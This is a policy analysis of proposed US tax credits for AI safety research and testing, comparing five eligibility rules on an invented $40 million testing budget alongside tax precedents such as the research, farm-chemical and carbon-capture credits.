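Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported in March that Americans for Responsible Innovation would press Republicans to include its proposed tax credit in that year's budget package. The package became law in July without the credit. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on safety research than it did the year before, publish its findings, and maintain a public safety policy. The group recommended that the credit expire after ten years.

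The memo lists eight areas of qualifying research, including alignment, transparency, data privacy, and protection against attacks. Neither the memo nor Haykel's explanation lists evaluations, red-teaming, or routine testing as a qualifying cost. Red-teaming a new safeguard would probably count as developing protections against attacks.

A claim for rerunning an old evaluation suite is more doubtful. The memo offers the credit for "AI security research and responsible development", and a developer could reasonably argue that responsible development includes testing a model before release. Haykel describes the credit more narrowly, as a credit for research on both subjects. The publication rule also favours the narrower reading, since a pass on a familiar test is hardly a research finding. Yet Haykel would require each claimant to publish a plan for evaluating its models and to state what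 it would do if they crossed dangerous thresholds. A developer would therefore need an evaluation plan to get the credit, but the credit might not cover the cost of carrying it out.

The Treasury and the IRS would administer the credit and could consult other agencies about the definitions. Publication would help outsiders judge the quality of the research, although developers could withhold sensitive details. Publication would not show whether a developer had spent $30 million on the work, and the proposal includes no specific procedure for checking this spending.

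Haykel's worked example uses an income exemption, which is worth much less than a credit of the same amount. Matrix, a fictional developer, has $1 billion of income before tax and $40 million of qualifying spending. Haykel exempts $10 million of Matrix's income from tax, an amount equal to 25% of its qualifying spending. At the 21% corporate rate, that exemption saves Matrix only $2.1 million, or 5.25% of its qualifying spending. A $10 million credit would reduce its tax bill by the full $10 million.

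The exemption is worth less than the research credit, which has an average effective rate of 8.2%. If the developer's entire $30 million test bill qualified, a true 25% credit would be worth $7.5 million and the exemption about $1.6 million. Haykel presents the exemption as one possible way to deliver the credit, so Congress could easily choose the more generous version.

The second problem is the rule that spending must rise each year. Haykel says this would reward only new spending, but the example applies the 25% rate to the whole $40 million. Matrix would get the full benefit if it had spent $39.9 million the year before, an increase of just $100,000, but nothing if it had spent $40 million in both years. A developer that tested unusually heavily before a major release could therefore lose the credit the following year.

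### Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's credit

In the abstract of their article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose combining the credit for safety research with incentives for customers to buy secure AI products. They would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and use the money for public safety work. The 2025 draft also included escalating tax penalties, according to TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025).

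The abstract does not mention testing, but accounts of the draft do. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed it, lists "adversarial robustness testing" among the expenses that would qualify, along with alignment research, interpretability work, and staff training. According to the summary on Arbel's website, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025) also gives testing as an example of safety research. Red-teaming would probably qualify under either description. Neither account distinguishes the first run of a test from the tenth, although the IRS could argue that the tenth was no longer research. Arbel's 2026 essay mentions red-teaming only as something a government might require.

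The two professors take the orphan drug credit as their model. That credit pays for clinical tests whether or not they are research, so it could support an argument for covering routine AI tests too. Arbel instead uses it to argue that a credit can change where companies spend their next dollar, even when they already have plenty of money, as drug companies did. He thinks a safety credit could do the same at a company like OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20% of its computing power but, by his account, left it with 1% or 2%.

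Under the draft, the IRS would check claims by drawing on its experience with research claims, requiring detailed safety documentation, and using industry benchmarks. Narotzki says the professors would start with broad categories of spending that the IRS can verify, then refine them. They acknowledge that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge AI work. According to Arbel's essay, the published article adds attestation and audit mechanisms to separate safety work from capabilities work.

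Benchmarks are risky for this purpose because, as Arbel himself reports, scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become generally more capable. An examiner who relied on them might reward a developer for making its model more capable rather than safer.

Arbel also doubts that developers would cheat. He argues that devising elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy into capabilities research would be irrational, especially when exposure would damage the company's reputation. But a developer could profit without diverting any money. It could describe $1 million of ordinary coding tests as safety tests and, at a 25% rate, collect $250,000. Congress tried to stop the same kind of relabelling in 1986.

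Taking back tax benefits is a better way to address ignored test results. Narotzki describes a rule under which a developer would lose its earlier tax benefits if its system caused a significant safety failure. A developer that released a model after seeing a bad test result would risk losing that money.

A tax credit for customers might do more for routine testing than the research credit would. In Arbel's example, a business would get a 10% credit for using an AI service that had passed a rigorous safety certification. Developers would probably have to test each new model to keep their certification, even if they learned nothing new from the tests. The credit would depend on passing the tests, not on their cost, so developers would have no reason to inflate their testing bills.

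## Five rules for a safety credit applied to one testing budget

Legislators who want a safety credit to cover testing must decide which tests qualify, and neither published proposal settles that. On the same testing budget, a developer would receive between $3.25 million and $8.75 million, depending on which of five plausible rules applied.

The budget is invented, and a real developer might divide its money quite differently. Suppose the developer spends $40 million on testing its sixth model, all in one tax year:

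- $6 million on designing new evaluations, such as a harder biology test
- $8 million on evaluations that guide changes in training, in which engineers train small models in different ways and use the scores to choose a recipe
- $5 million on a fixed evaluation suite that a script reruns on each checkpoint
- $7 million on open-ended red-teaming before release
- $3 million on rerunning known attacks against the release candidate
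- $2 million on checking that the copies on the company's servers behave like the approved model
- $6 million on testing after release, mostly monitoring and reruns of existing tests on the live service
- $3 million on writing safety reports.

Assume the credit is a flat 25%, with no base amount to exceed, and that every dollar goes on a type of cost the credit covers. The second assumption is generous, because much of the money would probably go on computing. The research credit covers some payments for computer use, but only if somebody else owns and operates the machines. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* argues that the Treasury's version of this condition may exclude companies that reserve capacity in another firm's data centre. A safety credit that used the research credit's list of expenses would have the same problem.

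In this example, the developer also owes enough tax to use the credit and claims no research credit for the same spending. Haykel suggests making the credit refundable for developers that are losing money, or letting them transfer it to another company.

### What each rule would pay

The rules differ in what a test must do to qualify:

- The research-only rule copies the definition of qualified research in section 41.
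- The pre-release rule covers all testing before release.
- The new-tests rule leaves out any test that the developer already had.
- The written-plan rule covers a test if a plan says in advance which result would change the model, its safeguards or its release.
- The two-rate rule pays 25% for research and 10% for most other tests.

The table shows the credit in millions of dollars:

| Spending | Cost | Research only | Pre-release | New tests | Written plan | Two rates |
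|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing new evaluations | 6 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Evaluations that guide training | 8 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Fixed suite on checkpoints | 5 | 0 or 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| Open-ended red-teaming | 7 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Known attacks on the release candidate | 3 | 0 or 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Checks on served copies | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
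| Testing after release | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| Safety reports | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **40** | **5.25 to 7.25** | **7.25** | **3.25** | **8.75** | **6.65** |

None of the rules pays for safety reports. Legislators can get reports without subsidising them, by making publication a condition of the credit.

Paying nothing for checks on served copies is harder to defend. A badly compressed copy might answer requests that the approved model refuses, so inspecting copies can prevent harm too. Covering the checks at the full rate would add only $0.5 million to the credit here. But a developer needs a working service and repeats these checks whenever it adds servers, so most of that money would probably pay for checks it would have made anyway.

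### Copying the research credit

The simplest rule to draft borrows a definition that already exists:

> The safety credit for a taxable year is 25 percent of the amount that a developer spends on safety testing that is qualified research under section 41(d).

The developer could claim the credit for designing evaluations and comparing training recipes. It could also claim the credit for red-teaming if it planned the search as a test of particular safeguards. The $8 million for the fixed suite and the known attacks is open to dispute, and the outcome could depend on which business component the developer names.

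If the developer names the model's safeguards as the component, experimentation is $21 million out of $29 million, or 72%. The research credit requires 80%, so the two sets of reruns earn no credit. If the developer names the whole model, which includes another $300 million of experiments, the share rises to 98%. The reruns can then qualify as other research, provided they aim to resolve a question about the model's design and no exclusion applies. The developer could gain $2 million by choosing the larger component.

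The research-only rule rewards learning how to build a safer model, which the ordinary research credit already does. A safety credit under this rule would mostly raise the subsidy for the same work, and Congress could do that more simply by increasing the research credit's rate for safety research.

A higher rate would also put more money at stake in the old disputes over whether testing is research or quality control. Classifying $1 million of quality control checks as an experiment is worth about $80,000 at the research credit's average effective rate, and would be worth $250,000 at 25%.

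An auditor would at least have settled law to apply, but would also need evidence that the experiment concerned safety. That is hard to show when the same training recipe improves both refusals and coding.

Testing after release would earn nothing unless the developer was already working on a new or improved component.

### Naming all testing before release

Legislators could avoid arguments about experimentation by naming the activity they want to subsidise:

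> The safety credit for a taxable year is 25 percent of what a developer spends, before first offering a model to customers, on designing or running tests of that model for hazards listed in Treasury regulations.

Congress has written a credit of this kind for businesses that make or sell farm chemicals. The Internal Revenue Code's *Sec. 45O Agricultural chemicals security credit* paid 30% of the cost of listed security measures until the end of 2012. The list included background checks, cameras, and "conducting a security vulnerability assessment". The assessment did not have to be new or produce new knowledge. Congress capped the credit at $2 million a year for each company and at $100,000 over six years for each facility.

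The Treasury could also add security measures to the farm credit's list by regulation. A similar power would help with AI, because its hazards change quickly. Arbel suggests updating the criteria for certifying safe AI products once or twice a year, and the Treasury could revise a list of hazards as often.

The farm credit also shows how a company might try to stretch a list of eligible costs. The IRS's *National Office Technical Advice Memorandum* (2015) concerns a company that made, leased and repaired equipment for transporting chemicals and other goods. Its parent amended two years of tax returns to claim the credit for repair shops and some manufacturing costs, partly by arguing that this spending protected the perimeter of the chemicals. The parent also wanted to count each piece of equipment as a separate facility with its own $100,000 limit.

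The IRS refused. The statute covered spending only "for the purpose of protecting" the chemicals, and the company already had to meet the manufacturing standards to lease out its equipment. The IRS also did not accept that each piece of equipment was a facility, because the equipment could not transport goods by itself.

A similar purpose clause would help keep ordinary coding tests out of a safety credit, but it might also exclude tests that legislators want to cover. In a memorandum that is not precedent, the IRS read the farm credit's clause to cover only substantially increased spending on better security. If an auditor read a safety credit the same way, a developer that had always run known attacks before release might get no credit for continuing to run them. Legislators could avoid the question by stating whether the credit covers tests that a developer already runs or that another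 law requires.

The credit gives a developer little reason to rerun tests needlessly. If it repeats its $3 million set of attacks for no reason, it collects $750,000 and loses the other $2.25 million. A developer can profit more easily by relabelling money it was going to spend anyway. It would gain $1 million by calling $4 million of coding benchmarks hazard tests, or by assigning the safety tests $4 million more than their share of a bill for rented servers.

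The developer could also postpone the official release date by calling the first months of public access a preview. It could then try to claim the credit for the $6 million of testing after release, worth another $1.5 million. A model used only internally would never be released, so all of its testing would count. A better draft would end the qualifying period when the developer starts charging customers or relying on the model for ordinary work, whichever comes first.

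An auditor would need the bills, the computing logs, the list of hazards and evidence of when people began using the model. A tax examiner could check most of this without help, which is the rule's main attraction.

The rule's worst feature is how it treats testing after release. A developer earns the 25% credit for running an attack the day before release but nothing for running it the day after, even though attackers keep looking for new methods. Encouraging developers to find faults before the public can reach them has some merit, but a developer that has just learned of a new attack on a live model should not have to wait for its next model to claim the credit for testing against that attack.

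### Crediting only new tests

A legislature worried about paying for routine work might restrict the credit to invention:

> The safety credit for a taxable year is 25 percent of what a developer spends to design, or to run for the first time, a test for a hazard or weakness that its existing tests cannot measure.

The rule costs the least, at $3.25 million, and supports the harder evaluations that developers need as models improve. Open-ended red-teaming qualifies because the experts are looking for weaknesses that no existing test covers. The rule excludes the $8 million for comparing training recipes because the engineers use standard tests to compare them, even though this may be the work in the budget most likely to make the model safer.

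The developer could game the rule with trivial changes. For example, it could replace 50 of the 1,000 questions in its fixed suite, call the result a new test, and claim $1.25 million for running it. The words "cannot measure" are meant to prevent this, but an auditor would have to compare the old and new questions and judge whether they test the same thing.

Even a small change to a test could do some harm. Developers learn a great deal by giving successive models the same test, and a credit for new tests would encourage them to keep changing the questions. Requiring at least half of the questions to be new would be easy to check, but it would encourage larger changes and make successive models even harder to compare.

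Legislators would also have to decide whether a test must be new to the whole field or only to the company claiming the credit. Under the company standard, five developers could each claim the credit for inventing the same evaluation, while the field standard would give a developer no credit for adopting a rival's better test.

The Treasury tried the stricter approach in a regulation in the Federal Register (2001), which allowed the research credit only if the company sought knowledge beyond what skilled professionals in the field commonly knew. Commenters warned that examiners with limited expertise might treat similar companies differently. In December of that year, the Treasury proposed dropping the requirement. An examiner would have at least as much trouble with AI tests, because developers keep many of the questions secret so that models cannot learn the answers.

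The new-tests rule's one advantage over the pre-release rule is that the release date does not matter. A developer that invents a test for a newly discovered attack can claim for it while the model is on sale. This advantage is worth little in this budget, because most of the money spent after release goes on existing tests.

### Requiring a written plan

A rule could instead depend on what the developer intends to do with the result:

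> The safety credit for a taxable year is 25 percent of what a developer spends to design or run qualifying tests of a model's hazards or safeguards. A test qualifies if, before running it, the developer records which results would cause it to change the model, its safeguards or its release, and what it would change.

In its plan, the developer might state that it will delay the release and rework the filter if the release candidate stops fewer than 99% of the known attacks. For the fixed suite, it could specify the score at which engineers will stop training and investigate. The wording for red-teaming has to be looser because nobody knows what the experts will find, but the developer can still name the kinds of failure that would delay the release.

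If a check on a served copy failed, engineers would normally repair the copy and leave the model alone, so the rule does not cover such checks. A developer might argue that withdrawing a faulty copy changes the release. If legislators do not want to pay for these checks, the final text should say that withdrawing a copy does not count as changing the release.

Haykel would require similar statements about dangerous thresholds, but a company-wide policy does not show that any particular test could affect a decision. The written-plan rule would require showing this for each test or group of tests.

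#### Precedents for plans

The closest precedent is the research credit's short-lived rule on written plans. In the January 2001 Federal Register notice, the IRS estimated that about 12,000 businesses would have to record the "principal questions to be answered" by their research, and that this would take each one between half an hour and two and a half hours a year.

If a company also wrote down why it believed the answers would go beyond common knowledge, and cooperated with the examiner, the IRS would presume that the company had met that requirement unless the evidence showed otherwise.

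In its December 2001 proposal to withdraw the rule, the Treasury cited a warning from Congress against unreasonable record-keeping. It also concluded that research varied too much between companies for one form of record to suit them all. Both reasons are weaker for a safety credit, because Congress would be imposing the requirement itself, on a small number of companies doing fairly similar work. The Treasury's alternative, letting a company agree with the IRS in advance on what records to keep, could still be useful.

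The tax credit for restoring old buildings is another precedent for making a tax benefit depend on a document that the claimant writes beforehand. Under section 47 of the Internal Revenue Code, an owner has to do a minimum amount of work within 24 months, or within 60 months if the owner expects to work in phases set out in architectural plans "completed before the rehabilitation begins".

The tax credit for capturing carbon dioxide has a more demanding requirement. JD Supra's *Treasury Establishes 45Q Carbon Capture Tax Credit Safe Harbor* explains that companies storing the gas underground report under Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules. According to EPA's *Subpart RR*, those rules require a company to write and follow an EPA-approved plan for monitoring the site. The Congressional Research Service's *Carbon Storage Requirements in the 45Q Tax Credit* says that some companies that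 inject the gas to extract oil do not need such a plan and may, under certain conditions, certify their own volumes.

Approval by an expert agency did not guarantee good plans. The Environmental Integrity Project (2023), an advocacy group, examined the 21 plans the EPA had approved by the end of October 2023 and judged them ambiguous and missing key elements.

Changes to another agency's programme can also disrupt a credit that relies on it. For the 2025 tax year, Treasury guidance allowed an independent expert to certify a company's report. The law firm Bracewell (2026) welcomed this as a way to preserve the credit but said it was not a lasting solution.

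#### Plans written to fit

A developer that only wanted the money could write a plan that commits it to nothing. It might promise to "consider further safeguards" after a bad score, set the trigger so high that no model would reach it, or promise a change too small to matter, such as adding a line to a safety report.

The statute could address the vaguest plans by requiring each plan to name a measurable result and a specific response wherever the test allows. An auditor could spot many unreachable triggers by checking earlier models' scores. If the last four models all stopped between 96% and 99% of known attacks, a plan to act only if the next one stops fewer than 50% is almost certainly a sham.

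A sensible rule would also let a developer amend its testing plan until it sees the results, as long as it keeps every dated version. The Treasury acknowledged in the Federal Register (2004) that companies often refine their understanding of a question, and of how to answer it, during an experiment.

If a result reaches the trigger and the developer does not take the planned action, the best compromise is probably to let it keep the credit for that test if it recorded a reason at the time, and to withdraw the credit if it recorded no reason or the reason is plainly false. The plan would mean very little if developers could ignore it and keep the credit, but automatic withdrawal would give them a reason to set triggers they will never reach and might make engineers hesitate to use a better response than the planned one.

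The auditor would need the plan, the result, and evidence of what the developer did next. Software can supply the dates and scores. A tax examiner is unlikely to have the expertise to judge whether a trigger was reasonable, so someone else would have to review at least a sample of the plans. The National Institute of Standards and Technology could do this if Congress gave it the staff. It is one of the federal agencies that Americans for Responsible Innovation would let the Treasury consult.

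#### Monitoring and the need for a cap

The written-plan rule treats testing the same before and after release. This makes sense for safety, because a developer can still add a filter or withdraw a model that is already on sale. But it also makes the rule the hardest to budget for. A developer could monitor every conversation that involves tools and qualify all of that monitoring with one written plan to act if the rate of misbehaviour passes some level. If the monitoring cost $60 million instead of $6 million, it would earn a credit of $15 million, more than all the other testing in the budget combined.

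A cap would solve that problem. Going by the farm chemical credit, the cap should apply to the whole company, with companies under common ownership treated as one. If each model had its own cap, a developer might try to call every update a separate model, much as the equipment company tried to treat each piece of equipment as a facility.

### Paying two rates

Congress does not have to choose between paying in full for a repeated test and paying nothing:

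> The safety credit for a taxable year is 25 percent of what a developer spends on safety testing that is qualified research under section 41(d), plus 10 percent of what it spends on other tests of a model's hazards or safeguards, except inspections of individual copies.

Here the $21 million of research earns a credit of $5.25 million. The fixed suite, the known attacks and the testing after release together cost $14 million and earn a credit of $1.4 million.

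The credit for old buildings also once had two rates. According to Tax Notes' *IRS Publishes Proposed Regs on Rehabilitation Credit*, until the 2017 tax act it paid 20% for certified historic structures and 10% for certain other buildings that had entered service before 1936. An auditor could tell the two apart by a certificate and a date. AI tests have no certificate to identify them as experiments, so a safety credit with two rates would be harder to police.

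The research credit has a kind of partial rate for software that serves both a company's internal administration and outsiders. The Treasury accepted a rough fraction to avoid disputes over exact amounts. Under the regulation in the eCFR, a company that cannot separate the two uses may count 25% of its research spending on the software if it expects outsiders to account for at least 10% of its use.

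A safety credit could treat tests with two purposes the same way. Suppose the $8 million comparison of training recipes measures coding ability as well as refusals, and nobody can separate the costs. Counting a quarter of the spending would give a credit of $500,000 instead of $2 million. This would remove the temptation to add a few safety questions to a coding benchmark and claim the credit on its full cost, though it may seem harsh.

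Under two rates, a developer that reclassifies $1 million of routine testing as research still gains $150,000, compared with $250,000 when routine tests earn no credit. But the rule also creates a new boundary between tests that earn 10% and work that earns no credit, so there would be more disputes, each over a smaller sum.

The auditor would have to make every decision the research-only rule requires and then check the costs in the lower category. Shared staff would be especially troublesome, since the same engineer might design an experiment in the morning and rerun known attacks in the afternoon. The IRS does not have to accept an estimate of research costs if documents exist to establish the actual figure. Developers would need time records that separate the two kinds of work.

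If the values developers place on a test are evenly spread, the lower rate costs about as much per extra test as the higher one. In the earlier example of a rerun that costs $1 million, a 25% credit changes the decision of a developer that values the test at between $750,000 and $1 million. A 10% credit changes it only if the developer values the test at between $900,000 and $1 million. The lower rate therefore prompts fewer extra tests, but it also pays less for tests that developers would have run anyway, and both fall roughly in proportion.

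Testing after release earns a credit under this rule with less risk to the budget. The $60 million spent on monitoring would bring a credit of $6 million. As drafted, the rule pays the same for monitoring whether or not anybody responds to the results. Congress could require a written plan for tests in the lower category. The credit in this example would stay at $6.65 million if the developer wrote the plans.

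The written-plan rule and the two-rate rule are the strongest of the five. Both cover repeated tests and testing after release, and neither gives the developer a reason to abandon a useful old test.

### The best case for a written plan

Two hypothetical developers each spend $3 million running known attacks against a release candidate, and each finds that its safeguards stop only 97% of them. One holds its model back and rebuilds the filter. The other releases on schedule, as it had already decided to do whatever the score. Each developer would receive $750,000 under the pre-release rule and at least $300,000 under the two-rate rule. Under the written-plan rule, the second developer could not honestly have claimed the credit, because no result would have changed what it did.

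The rule also treats automated tests fairly. A passed test that nobody studies probably earns no research credit, but it may still have protected the public if a failure would have stopped the training. A plan made in advance to stop training after a failure is good evidence of this, and the developer does not have to pretend that each passed test was an experiment.

It also doesn't matter whether the test legally counts as research, quality control or debugging. A developer gains nothing by relabeling it, which removes most of the disputes that make the research credit hard to apply to testing.

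Developers will sometimes write insincere plans, but a plan leaves more evidence of cheating than the other rules do. An auditor can check whether a developer kept its promise to delay a release after a score of 97%, while whether a test was a real experiment is partly a matter of opinion. An auditor who finds three ignored triggers in a year has a strong reason to examine the rest of the claim.

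The paperwork is light compared with the credit. The IRS's highest estimate of the time a company would spend on paperwork under the 2001 rule was two and a half hours a year. If the developer groups its tests under 60 plans and spends that long on each, it needs 150 hours to support a credit of $8.75 million.

### The best case for two rates

The first argument for two rates is that the government may not review the plans properly. The EPA has engineers on its staff, and critics still found the carbon storage plans it approved ambiguous. The federal government may not have enough people who can tell whether a trigger for a biology test is sensible, and developers would compete to hire the few who can. The two-rate rule can work without them. The IRS already has a definition of qualified research and decades of court decisions about it, and for the lower-rate category it needs little more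 than a list of tests and their costs.

It is also reasonable to pay a higher rate for research than for rerunning known attacks. Research can help every developer that learns about it, whereas rerunning a known attack protects only the people whom one model might harm. The written-plan rule does not make this distinction.

The strongest argument for a lower rate on repeated tests is that nobody knows how many extra tests a credit would produce. Congress could start with 10% for repeated tests and require developers to report how many they run. It could then raise or abolish that rate when the credit came up for renewal, which would be after ten years if legislators adopted the limit that Americans for Responsible Innovation recommends. If developers would have run every repeated test anyway, the 10% credit would have wasted $1.4 million a year on this budget, compared with $3.5 million at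 the full 25%.
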